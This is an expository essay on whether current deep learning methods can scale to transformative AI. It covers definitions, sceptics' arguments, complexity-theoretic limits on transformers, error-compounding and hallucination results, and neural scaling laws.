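# Whether current deep learning can scale to transformative AI, and what follows for alignment and governance if it cannot

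## The claim, its versions and the terms it uses

Deep learning is the technique behind almost all of today's prominent AI systems. Engineers build a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure tunes those numbers on huge amounts of data. Since about 2020 the leading companies have improved their systems largely by using larger networks, more data and more computing power. Many people in the industry expect this scaling to produce AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Others make the sceptical case that the present methods will not produce such AI, however far anyone scales them. A great deal of investment and much of the worry about AI depend on who is right.

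The two sides often argue about different claims, because "present methods" and "will not" can each mean several things.

### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Developers start with pretraining, in which they run trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and code through a network. At each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty, called the loss, equal to −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if p was 50 per cent and 4.6 if it was 1 per cent. A procedure called gradient descent works out which small change to each of the network's adjustable numbers would lower the loss, and makes those changes. After trillions of such predictions, the result is a large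 language model (LLM), which can continue almost any text plausibly and has picked up grammar, facts and programming languages.

A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably do what a user wants. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on human ratings, and then apply reinforcement learning to tasks that a program can check. On a programming problem, for example, the model makes many attempts, a program runs tests on each one, and the training procedure makes the steps in the successful attempts more probable. Nobody has to write out the solution. The method works best in verifiable domains, such as formal mathematics or code with tests, where checking takes little effort. One of the main disagreements between the two sides is how far the gains carry over to work that a program cannot check.

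A model can also use more computation while producing an answer. It can write out its reasoning at length first, or make many attempts and have a vote or a checker pick one. This improves the answers but makes each one more expensive.

Finally, developers give the model tools by wrapping it in ordinary software called a "harness". The model outputs a command, for example to search the web or run some code. The harness executes the command and adds the result to the text that the model reads next, and this loop repeats until the task is finished. A model working in such a loop is called an agent. The engineer Marc Brooker (2025) argues that the capabilities of the whole system are what matter, since LLMs with code interpreters, databases and browsers can do things that LLMs alone cannot. In ordinary use, though, the numbers inside the network stay fixed, so an agent retains what it finds out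 from one day to the next only if the harness saves it as notes.

### Transformative AI and AGI

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described it as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky added a more detailed version, under which any one of these would be enough:

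- AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing whatever technology drives such a transition;
- AI that could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages;
- a technology centred on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of the transition.

The science and jobs conditions describe abilities, so a system might meet them in a laboratory before anything changed outside it. The comparison with the industrial revolution is about effects, and so is the wider argument. Karnofsky accepted that neither definition strictly implies the other.

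Later writers wanted something they could measure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field published by the think tank RAND and drafted largely by language models, reports two common yardsticks: a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, or the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive labour. The growth yardstick is very demanding. The world economy has lately grown by about 3 per cent a year, a rate at which it doubles in about 23 years. At 30 per cent a year, it would double in under three years.

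People tend to take "transformative AI" to mean something much milder than Karnofsky meant. Open Philanthropy later complained that most newcomers misunderstand its definition, and partly blamed the ubiquitous talk of a "4th industrial revolution". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes the same distinction, noting that consultants were already describing how AI transforms business and that such effects fall far short of Karnofsky's meaning. Even a product with a billion users may not meet his definition.

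Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by what a system can do. Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is close to the wording of OpenAI's charter. They also list stricter definitions, including one that requires a system to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task.

An AI system could be transformative without being AGI, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a system might read the scientific literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up technology as the industrial revolution did, yet be unable to run a shop or look after a child. It would be transformative but not AGI. The scientific half of this example comes from Karnofsky. Conversely, a system that matched people at every kind of office work but cost a thousand times their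 wages to run would be AGI, yet it would have little effect on the economy. A sceptic about *transformative* AI therefore needs more than an argument that today's methods fall short of AGI.

### Three things "the current paradigm" can mean

"Current deep learning" can refer to text prediction alone, which means pretraining ever larger networks on ever more text and using the resulting models. It can also refer to the full 2026 recipe, which companies are now scaling and which adds reinforcement learning, long reasoning, tools and a harness. The broadest meaning covers any neural network that learns by gradient descent, whatever its data or design.

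Some well-known arguments apply only to text prediction. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta and founded the company AMI Labs, compares the data used to train a language model with the data a child takes in. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reports his calculation. A model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens at three bytes each, or roughly 100 terabytes, which is nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and at two megabytes a second the optic nerve has carried about as much data. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. Even if he is right, his argument doesn't rule out the full recipe, because developers also train on images and video, and reinforcement learning produces experience that nobody ever wrote down. Nor does it rule out neural networks in general, since LeCun's own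 alternative is built from them.

The arguments of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has persistently criticised deep learning for decades, show how much the answer depends on how the terms are defined. In a post of May 2026, Marcus (2026) restated the thesis of his 2022 article "Deep learning is hitting a wall" that scaling pure LLMs would not reach AGI and that the field would have to bring in symbolic tools, meaning programs that follow explicit rules. He thinks events have proved him right, and cites Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as evidence. According to Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, its leaked source code has at its centre a file of 3,167 lines, largely an IF-THEN structure with 486 branch points. He therefore calls Claude Code neurosymbolic, meaning that it combines a neural network with a classical rule-following program.

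If all of this is true, Marcus was right about text prediction, and the industry went on to build something that works better. But a correct forecast about the approach companies abandoned is no evidence that the one they adopted will stall, so the facts that support the 2022 article also weaken any attempt to use it against the 2026 recipe. They equally weaken the claim that an agent's successes come from scale alone. Marcus also writes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic and not because of scaling, but the leaked code cannot show this. A test would keep the harness and swap in a weaker model, then keep the original model and strip down the harness, and compare how much performance drops in each case.

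### Four strengths of the claim

"Will not get there" has grades too, and different evidence bears on each.

- *Impossible in principle.* No quantity of data or computation would be enough. This needs something close to a proof about what such networks can represent or learn.
- *Possible but unaffordable.* Enough scaling would work, but the bill outruns the world's supply of data, chips, power or money. Marcus, in *Breaking news*, argued along these lines that the exponential demand for data must sooner or later exceed what exists.
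- *Possible but only after decades.* The methods keep improving, slowly. Only the rate of progress is in dispute.
- *Insufficient without a new idea.* Scaling levels off short of the goal, and someone has to invent a successor method.

The last of these is not a forecast of delay, though people often hear it as one. The new idea might come next year, or a company might already have it and not have published it. Sarma and colleagues group together everyone who expects deep learning to need more than scale, and that group's dates for AGI range from the 2030s to the 2050s or later. The claim also can never turn out false if each successful addition to the recipe counts as a new idea.

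Most of the famous critics belong in this last group, though they differ about what is missing.

The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Marcus called the result amazing but denied that it meant AGI had arrived, because the proof relied on an exceptional human guide and on formal checking that few other fields can offer (*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, 2026). LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October that the next breakthrough will come from "world models", which learn to predict the physical consequences of actions, though he granted that LLMs excel at code and mathematics (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzle tests, considers LLMs an inefficient base for AGI but expects economically useful work to be automated before AGI arrives,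 according to a podcast summary published by the crypto exchange MEXC. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that LLMs are a dead end because they imitate people's words and do not learn continually from the results of their own actions. Two months later, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that the age of scaling had given way to an age of research, since models generalise far worse than people, and estimated that a system that learns as people do is 5 to 20 years away.

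Chollet's position differs from the others. If machines took over most useful work before AGI existed, that could meet Karnofsky's jobs condition, so a sceptic about AGI may not be a sceptic about transformative AI. Chollet, like LeCun, also keeps neural networks. His laboratory Ndea set out to merge deep learning with program synthesis, the automatic search for programs that solve a given task. Sutskever's dates do not suggest a long wait. None of the five defends the strongest claim about the broadest paradigm, which is that no network trained by gradient descent could ever achieve transformative AI.

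### A short history of the dispute

Sutton also wrote the essay that believers in scaling most like to cite. "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) reviews seventy years of work on chess, Go, speech and vision and concludes that researchers who build in human knowledge gain at first, then lose to general methods that use more computation. The essay favours search and learning but makes no predictions about language models. A year later, researchers at OpenAI published the first scaling laws for these models, which are fitted curves showing that prediction error falls smoothly as model size, data and computation grow. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote of scaling, "The Game is Over!"

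Marcus had published "Deep learning is hitting a wall" two months earlier. Its central passage, reprinted in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025), makes two objections. The objections are that the curves measure how well a model predicts words, which is different from comprehension, and that they are observations, like Moore's law about computer chips, that might stop holding. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". LeCun joked that cars with AI driving aids weren't hitting walls either. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that by July 2026 LeCun was calling LLMs a dead end himself.

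Late in 2024 the doubts spread to investors and executives. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said that models were hitting the same ceiling, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, echoed the remark about Moore's law. But Nadella also pointed to computation at the time of answering as a way to keep improving models, and OpenAI's o3 soon showed what this change of method could do. Chollet, one of the leading critics, argued in an analysis reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison that LLMs struggle with novelty in a single pass and that o3 overcame this by searching over chains of reasoning.

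The disputes of 2025 were mostly about whether that change counted. Marcus replied in February that the new systems did well on mathematics and code because developers can generate verified data in those fields, and that they would do worse in the open-ended world. In March a poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence found that 76 per cent of respondents doubted that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, a phrase that leaves the paradigm undefined, as *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* recounts. Apple's paper *The Illusion of Thinking* then reported that reasoning models failed on large versions of puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi. Brooker replied that a model with a code interpreter solves the puzzle easily, and had for several generations. Both could be right, because Apple tested models alone and Brooker was describing systems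 that combine a model with other tools.

By autumn 2026 the defenders had lost patience with the doubters. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have said the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium Prize problems, and complains of a "neverending shell game" in which doubters always demand the next feat. The complaint is fair against anyone who once named such a test and now disowns it, but Marcus can point out that he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help mathematics most. The two sides partly agree on this. Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could cause human extinction and who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to extend to "anything you can definitely test". They differ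 over how much that covers, since Yudkowsky includes the improvement of AI itself and Marcus thinks the list is short.

### Capability and priorities

The sceptical case is a claim about capability. Sceptics often make a separate claim about what to worry about, which is that researchers and governments should turn from revolutionary harms, such as permanent loss of human control, to conventional ones, such as fraud, accidents and job loss.

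A person's view of how far current AI can go doesn't determine which risks they worry about or work on. LeCun and Marcus both have a low opinion of LLMs, but they differ on the dangers of AI. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports LeCun's position. The same week, Marcus discussed fears of AI models escaping control on television and called the industry's self-regulation "not enough" (PBS News, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026). Someone could also expect transformative AI soon and still work on fraud, on the grounds that we know how to reduce it.

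Drawing conclusions about priorities from a claim about capability requires further premises, for instance that no successor method will arrive soon and that preparation can safely wait until one does. It also requires a judgment about how small a chance must be before it can be ignored. In 2016 Karnofsky estimated a probability of "at least 10%" that transformative AI would arrive within twenty years, and treated that as enough reason to make its risks a major priority.

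## Theoretical arguments about what neural networks can compute and learn

A mathematical proof that scaling cannot work would settle the question regardless of how much companies spent, and several researchers have offered one, or something close to one. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make the broadest claim in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, arguing that AGI is mathematically impossible because people are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, with or without computers. Their central premise is that thinking takes place in open-ended, "non-ergodic" environments, meaning roughly that even a very long record of the past does not reveal the odds of what comes next.

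The premise may well be true, but the inference is weak, because people act competently in the same environments without an accurate model of them. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that competent behaviour requires the kind of model they rule out. Narrower arguments, about particular architectures or ways of learning, are easier to check.

### Answering at once and reasoning in steps

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and sends these lists through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets all positions draw in information from other positions at the same time. This design suits chips that perform many operations in parallel, which helps companies train transformers at enormous scale. But the stack has the same number of layers whether the input has ten tokens or ten million,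 so a long problem gets no more consecutive steps than a short one.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) made this precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* by comparing transformers with a class of circuits called TC⁰. These circuits are networks of simple gates, each of which checks whether enough of its inputs are switched on. The number of gates may grow as a fixed power of the input length, but the longest path from input to output may not grow. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that these circuits can imitate any transformer that answers in one pass, provided that the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Such a transformer can therefore solve only problems in TC⁰.

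Most computer scientists believe that TC⁰ is much smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows as a fixed power of the input length. Nobody has proved this, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) lists the question as open. The impossibility results that follow therefore all depend on a conjecture.

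Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a transformer must work out where it ends up after a written list of swaps. If the usual conjectures hold, no transformer that answers in one pass can do this for lists of every length. But a deep enough network could in principle handle any list that anyone is likely to type, by merging the swaps in pairs, then merging the pairs, and so on. Twenty rounds of merging would cover about a million swaps. Other problems, such as working out everything that follows from a long list of if-then rules, have no known shortcut of this kind. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their bounds apply only to exact solutions on sufficiently long inputs.

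They also exclude models that read their own output, as current models do when they write out a chain of thought before answering. In the cups example, a model can write down the ball's position after each swap, so each pass only has to look up the last position and apply the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the range of problems a transformer can solve depends on the number of steps it writes.

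| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at best, with no known practical example |
| About n | Any puzzle with a fixed number of states, including the cups |
| About n² | Also whether a route exists through a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

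The proofs of the positive results have a transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, and the text serves as the machine's memory. To find the machine's current position on its tape, the transformer adds up the machine's past movements. It then uses attention to find the machine's last visit to that position and reads off the symbol written then. The construction needs an idealised form of attention and a small change to the standard architecture. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary attention can also imitate any Turing machine if the length of their reasoning is unlimited.

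The remaining objection is that long reasoning takes too much computation. For an input of 10,000 tokens, n² steps means 100 million passes through a large model, and Merrill and Sabharwal doubt that reasoning on that scale is practical. A model with tools can use less computation by writing a short program to track the cups. The theory identifies a real weakness of models that answer at once and helps explain why long reasoning improved them so much, but any limit it places on the 2026 recipe also applies to an ordinary computer.

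### Learning human behaviour from examples

A transformer that could track the cups may exist even if no training procedure can find it. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that no procedure can find a system that thinks like a human. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw samples free of error and bias, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented.

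The engineer's task looks very easy. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of those that a person might show in situation s. A program that picks at random behaves like a person with probability |B_s|/|B|. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit, that does slightly better:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here n is the length of the situation's description. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. The method also doesn't have to succeed every time.

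The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable. The problem supplies a stream of inputs with yes-or-no labels and asks whether some short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly by running the method on these samples and checking whether the best resulting program beats chance on fresh ones. Most experts assume that the hardest problems of this type have no fast solution, and if so, Ingenia's method cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", and that people who find such systems human-like have not tested them hard enough.

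*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the flaw is in the step that feeds the Perfect-vs-Chance samples to Ingenia's method. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof assumes one that works on any data a fast program can generate, including the output of cryptographic functions designed to look like noise. A method could learn human behaviour well and fail on such output, and it could not then be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. So the proof shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists had known since the 1980s.

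Guerzhoy also shows that the argument's mathematics stays the same if the situations are photographs and the behaviours are labels. If the argument were sound, it would therefore also prove that no machine can learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection on which neural networks succeeded in 2012, or even to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Repairing the proof would require a mathematical description of human behaviour and a demonstration that it contains patterns as hard to learn as cryptographic noise. The complicated algorithms people can carry out are a weak source of such patterns, because people usually need pen and paper to follow them, and data that include the written steps are easier to learn from. A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to pick up some patterns more readily than others. Guerzhoy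 claims only that nobody has proved that no method can have the right bias for human thought, not that any known method has it. Children do learn to behave like people from limited experience, with whatever biases evolution gave them.

Van Rooij and Guest have not changed their minds. In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Radboud University's announcement of their 2026 paper, van Rooij repeats that companies will not get close even with astronomical resources. That may be true, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it. The theorem is also about human-like AI, and transformative AI need not be human-like.

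### Errors in long answers

LeCun's best-known mathematical objection to language models is that longer answers are less likely to be correct. A language model produces an answer one token at a time, and every token becomes part of the input for the next. Let e be the probability that a given token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. If errors are independent and nothing repairs them, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.001, that is about 37 per cent for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005 per cent for 10,000. PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* reports that LeCun described the problem as "not fixable (without a major redesign)" in his slides of September 2025.

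Suppose that the model, or a program that checks its work, corrects nine errors in ten. The effective error rate falls to 0.0001, and the chance of a correct 1,000-token answer rises to about 90 per cent. But this only postpones the decline, because at 10,000 tokens the chance is back to 37 per cent. In his original posts, which the Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, LeCun granted that training can reduce e but denied that it can remove the problem.

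His formula does not apply if errors can be corrected later. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes a two-state model in which an answer can go off track and come back. If it goes off track with probability 0.001 per token and returns with probability 0.01, then in the long run it is on track 0.01/(0.01 + 0.001), or about 91 per cent, of the time. This figure does not fall as the text gets longer. It is also the relevant figure for a chain of reasoning, where wrong turns do no harm if the final answer is right. A proof checker provides this kind of recovery by rejecting a faulty step so that the model can try again. Miranda suggests fitting both formulas to the success rates of real systems, but reports no results.

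*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues, in reply to LeCun, that the serious errors fall on a few key tokens, and cites a measurement that only about 9 per cent of tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context. Concentrating the errors does not by itself make a correct answer more likely. If all the errors fall on 90 of 1,000 tokens and the average error rate is still 0.001, each key token goes wrong with probability 0.011, and the chance of getting all 90 right is about 37 per cent, the same as if the errors were spread evenly. The improvement comes entirely from a further hypothesis, that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. A constant share of 9 per cent would count against that hypothesis, and Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fitted their model to data.

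They have better evidence from majority voting. When researchers sampled many answers to each of a set of school mathematics questions and took the most common one, accuracy rose by 17.9 percentage points. The model's mistakes evidently varied between attempts, while its correct answers agreed. Voting helps little when the model lacks a fact, because every attempt then fails in the same way.

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes models that, without such help, reliably fix an error when the prompt attributes it to someone else but miss the identical error in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89.3 per cent. The figure measures how much of the gap between the two cases disappeared, not the share of errors caught. A single word could hardly help so much if generating text token by token made recovery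 impossible. The long machine-checked proofs of 2026 also fit a model that allows for recovery much better than they fit LeCun's formula, although they come from a field where checking is unusually easy.

Any probability distribution over texts is a product of next-token probabilities, so a sufficiently powerful next-token predictor could in principle represent any kind of writing or problem-solving. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) makes this point but adds that such models may be unable to plan, a concern that accumulating errors capture only in part. In a debate with LeCun that The Decoder covered, the physicist Adam Brown compared next-token prediction to evolution, whose simple objective also produced great complexity. Neither the concern nor the analogy is a proof, and only experiments can show what training on this objective produces.

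### The child's eyes and the internet's text

The arithmetic in LeCun's comparison of text with vision, which he repeated in November 2026, is correct. On his figures, 30 trillion tokens at three bytes each come to 90 terabytes, and a four-year-old's optic nerve has carried 115 terabytes. With the lower figure of 20 trillion tokens, the text comes to 60 terabytes, and the child has received almost twice as much data.

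Those totals are close enough that LeCun's conclusion must depend on what the data contain rather than how much there is. IT之家 reports that he thinks text captures only a narrow, abstract part of human knowledge, and that models trained on it lack a solid intuition for physics, causality and space.

Two datasets of the same size in bytes can also hold different amounts of information, which in the technical sense measures how unpredictable the data are. Most of what a child sees in one second repeats what it saw the second before. Text is partly predictable too, and a model's loss measures how much. An average loss of 2 per token, for example, corresponds to about 2.9 bits of unpredictable content, compared with the 24 bits used to store a three-byte token. At that rate, 30 trillion tokens hold about 11 terabytes of information. A fair comparison needs a similar figure for the optic nerve,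 which LeCun's calculation does not include.

Even that would not show which data teach more. Static on a television screen is almost completely unpredictable and teaches nothing, while a page of a physics textbook condenses centuries of experiments. People who are blind from birth receive none of LeCun's 115 terabytes, yet they become as intelligent as anyone else. Their case is evidence against the importance of the optic nerve, but it doesn't show whether text alone would be enough, because they can still touch, hear and act on the world. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, agrees with LeCun on that question and cites young children as evidence that there is far more to intelligence than language.

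Training on video tests the argument more directly. LeCun's former colleagues at Meta trained a family of models called V-JEPA on video. According to PPC Land, the models' prediction errors rise sharply when an object in a video violates basic physics. This supports LeCun's view that video can teach models about the physical world, and shows that deep learning can acquire some physical intuition. His remaining disagreement with the large companies is about design, since he thinks models should predict an abstract summary of a scene rather than every pixel. Unlike a model that only watches video, a child can also push a cup off the table to see what happens, a difference the byte count leaves out.

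### Hallucination and the option to abstain

Language models sometimes produce fluent falsehoods, called hallucinations. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) argues that hallucination is the normal condition of these models, because they sample from a probability distribution over words and nothing in that process separates true continuations from false ones. On this view, greater scale makes the output more fluent but not better grounded.

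This is an argument, not a theorem, and one of its premises is doubtful. Arbuzov and colleagues cite experiments in which networks gave wrong answers, but researchers could recover the right answer from the middle layers more than 80 per cent of the time. Networks therefore seem to contain some information that distinguishes true from false. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also make an exception for systems with external constraints, which covers a model with a search engine or a proof checker.

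Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) proved that correct answers can be defined so that every possible model gets at least one question wrong. Using diagonalization, a standard technique from logic, they list all possible models and define the correct answers to differ from the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second question, and so on. The result applies to every computer program, and it does not show how often a model will be wrong or whether anyone would ask the questions it gets wrong.

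Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a more informative theorem in the same year. It concerns how calibrated models, whose probabilities match real frequencies, handle facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a calibrated model will invent birthdays at a rate of about 20 per cent. The reasoning comes from a method for estimating how many species a survey has missed. The share of items seen once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. A calibrated model must give new items that much probability, and it has no way to distinguish the true ones from the false.

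The theorem assumes a model that always produces an answer. In 2025 Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues pointed out that hallucination is easy to avoid: a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator can reply "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would be nearly useless, so the practical question is how many questions a model can answer at a tolerable error rate. They attribute hallucination partly to how models are scored. If wrong answers and abstentions both earn nothing, a guess with a 30 per cent chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average, but it loses 0.4 on average if wrong answers lose a point. Developers can therefore train models to abstain more, and today's leading models already differ widely in how often they guess.

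*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) gives a formal argument that abstaining limits what an AI can solve. If a system is accurate and some group of people trusts it to be accurate, the theorem implies that it cannot solve every problem that people can solve with a proof. Roughly, someone can write a program that asks the AI what the program will do, and then does the opposite. Any answer would be wrong, so an accurate AI has to abstain, but a person who trusts the AI can foresee this and work out what the program will do. The same trick would work against a person whom the program consulted. The theorem rules out a perfect reasoner, but designing drugs or running a factory seldom involves questions of this kind.

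### Worst cases and trained systems

Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1992 that training can be extremely hard even for a tiny network with two hidden units and one output. Deciding whether any setting of its weights classifies a given set of examples correctly is NP-complete, so no fast method exists for all cases unless P equals NP. The proof is correct, but it is a poor guide to whether large networks can be trained in practice. Developers train networks with billions of weights because their data are evidently not the data that make training hard, and because they do not need a perfect fit.

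*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) draws from it the more careful lesson that a network's ability to represent a solution gives no general reason to expect training to find one within a realistic budget. This limits the support that optimists can take from the results on chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that suitable transformers exist for every problem in P, but their proof gives little indication of which ones gradient descent will find.

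The sceptics have difficulty extending their argument from the worst case to the cases that matter. Guerzhoy compares the intractability proof to a claim that one logic puzzle must be hard because puzzles of its general type are. Many such puzzles have a special structure that makes them easy. A theorem against transformative AI would require a mathematical description of work such as scientific research, and a proof that hard cases are common in that work and that approximate answers won't do. No one has produced either. People can't reliably solve large NP-complete problems either, but they still brought about the industrial revolution.

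## Scaling curves and the supply of data, chips, power and money

No theorem shows that scaling must fail, so the dispute is largely about two measurable quantities: how much a model improves when developers spend more on it, and how much more they can spend. The improvement follows a surprisingly regular pattern, which both sides cite.

### The scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They then measured the loss on text the models had not seen. When only one resource was scarce, the loss followed a simple formula:

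L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095

L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.050

Here L is the average loss per token, N is the number of parameters (excluding those that encode vocabulary and word positions), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. C is the computation used in training, assuming the developer picks the best model size for that amount of computation. The constants N_c, D_c and C_c come from the fit. Their values depend on how the text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning. C is roughly 6 × N × D operations (additions or multiplications), because each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

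Because the exponents are so small, reducing the loss takes large increases in computation. With an exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 times as much computation.

| Resource | Exponent | Fall in loss from doubling it | Multiple needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5.1% | about 9,000 |
| Data | 0.095 | 6.4% | about 1,500 |
| Computation | 0.050 | 3.4% | about 1,000,000 |

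If training computation grows fourfold a year, a millionfold increase takes ten years.

These formulas can't hold forever, since they let the loss fall to zero. Nobody can predict every next word, and Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curves must eventually flatten. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put a floor into the formula, which they fitted to more than 400 models:

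L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the lowest loss any model could reach, since the text itself is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added because the network is finite, and the third is the loss added because its training data is finite. A and B set the size of these two terms, and α and β set how fast they shrink as the network and the data grow. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

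Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that, with ten times the computation, developers train a model 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times the data. The formula fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues implied that the model and the data should each be about 3.2 times larger. To test this, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with the same computation as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, a fall of less than 3 per cent. Yet Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests, and scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

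The fitted numbers are less certain than they first looked. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of the data and disputed the published error margins. A reanalysis cited by *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) puts α at 0.35 and β at 0.37.

With a floor in the formula, a good model's total loss cannot be halved, because most of it is the floor, E, and a developer can reduce only the excess above that. If model size and training data grow in the best proportion, the excess is inversely proportional to computation raised to the power αβ/(α + β), which is 0.15 on the original fit and 0.18 on the reanalysis. Halving the excess therefore takes roughly 50 to 90 times more computation. "A million times" and "fifty times" are both fair descriptions of how language models scale, and they differ mainly because the first counts the whole loss as error and the second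 counts only the part above the floor.

### Why one curve supports two readings

The philosopher Toby Ord made the pessimistic case from the 2020 curves in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). The curves look like steady declines because both axes are logarithmic. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the computation needed grows as the twentieth power of the accuracy. Computer scientists seldom call a problem tractable if the computation it needs grows faster than the third power.

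Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, compare the scaling curves with methods from scientific simulation. A Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity by random sampling, has an exponent of 0.5, so cutting its error tenfold takes 100 times more computation, which scientists already consider a lot. With an exponent of 0.1, a generous rounding of the figures for parameters and data, the same gain takes 10¹⁰ times more, and with the exponent of 0.05 for computation it takes 10²⁰ times more. Coveney and Succi conclude that scaling can't make language models reliable enough for science, whether or not the curve ever turns upwards.

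Their comparison treats loss as error, which they admit is "not entirely correct". A simulation with zero error has found the true solution, but a language model can incur loss without making a mistake, for example by putting "big" where the author wrote "large". They also accept that errors in intermediate reasoning often do no harm, because a model can revise them.

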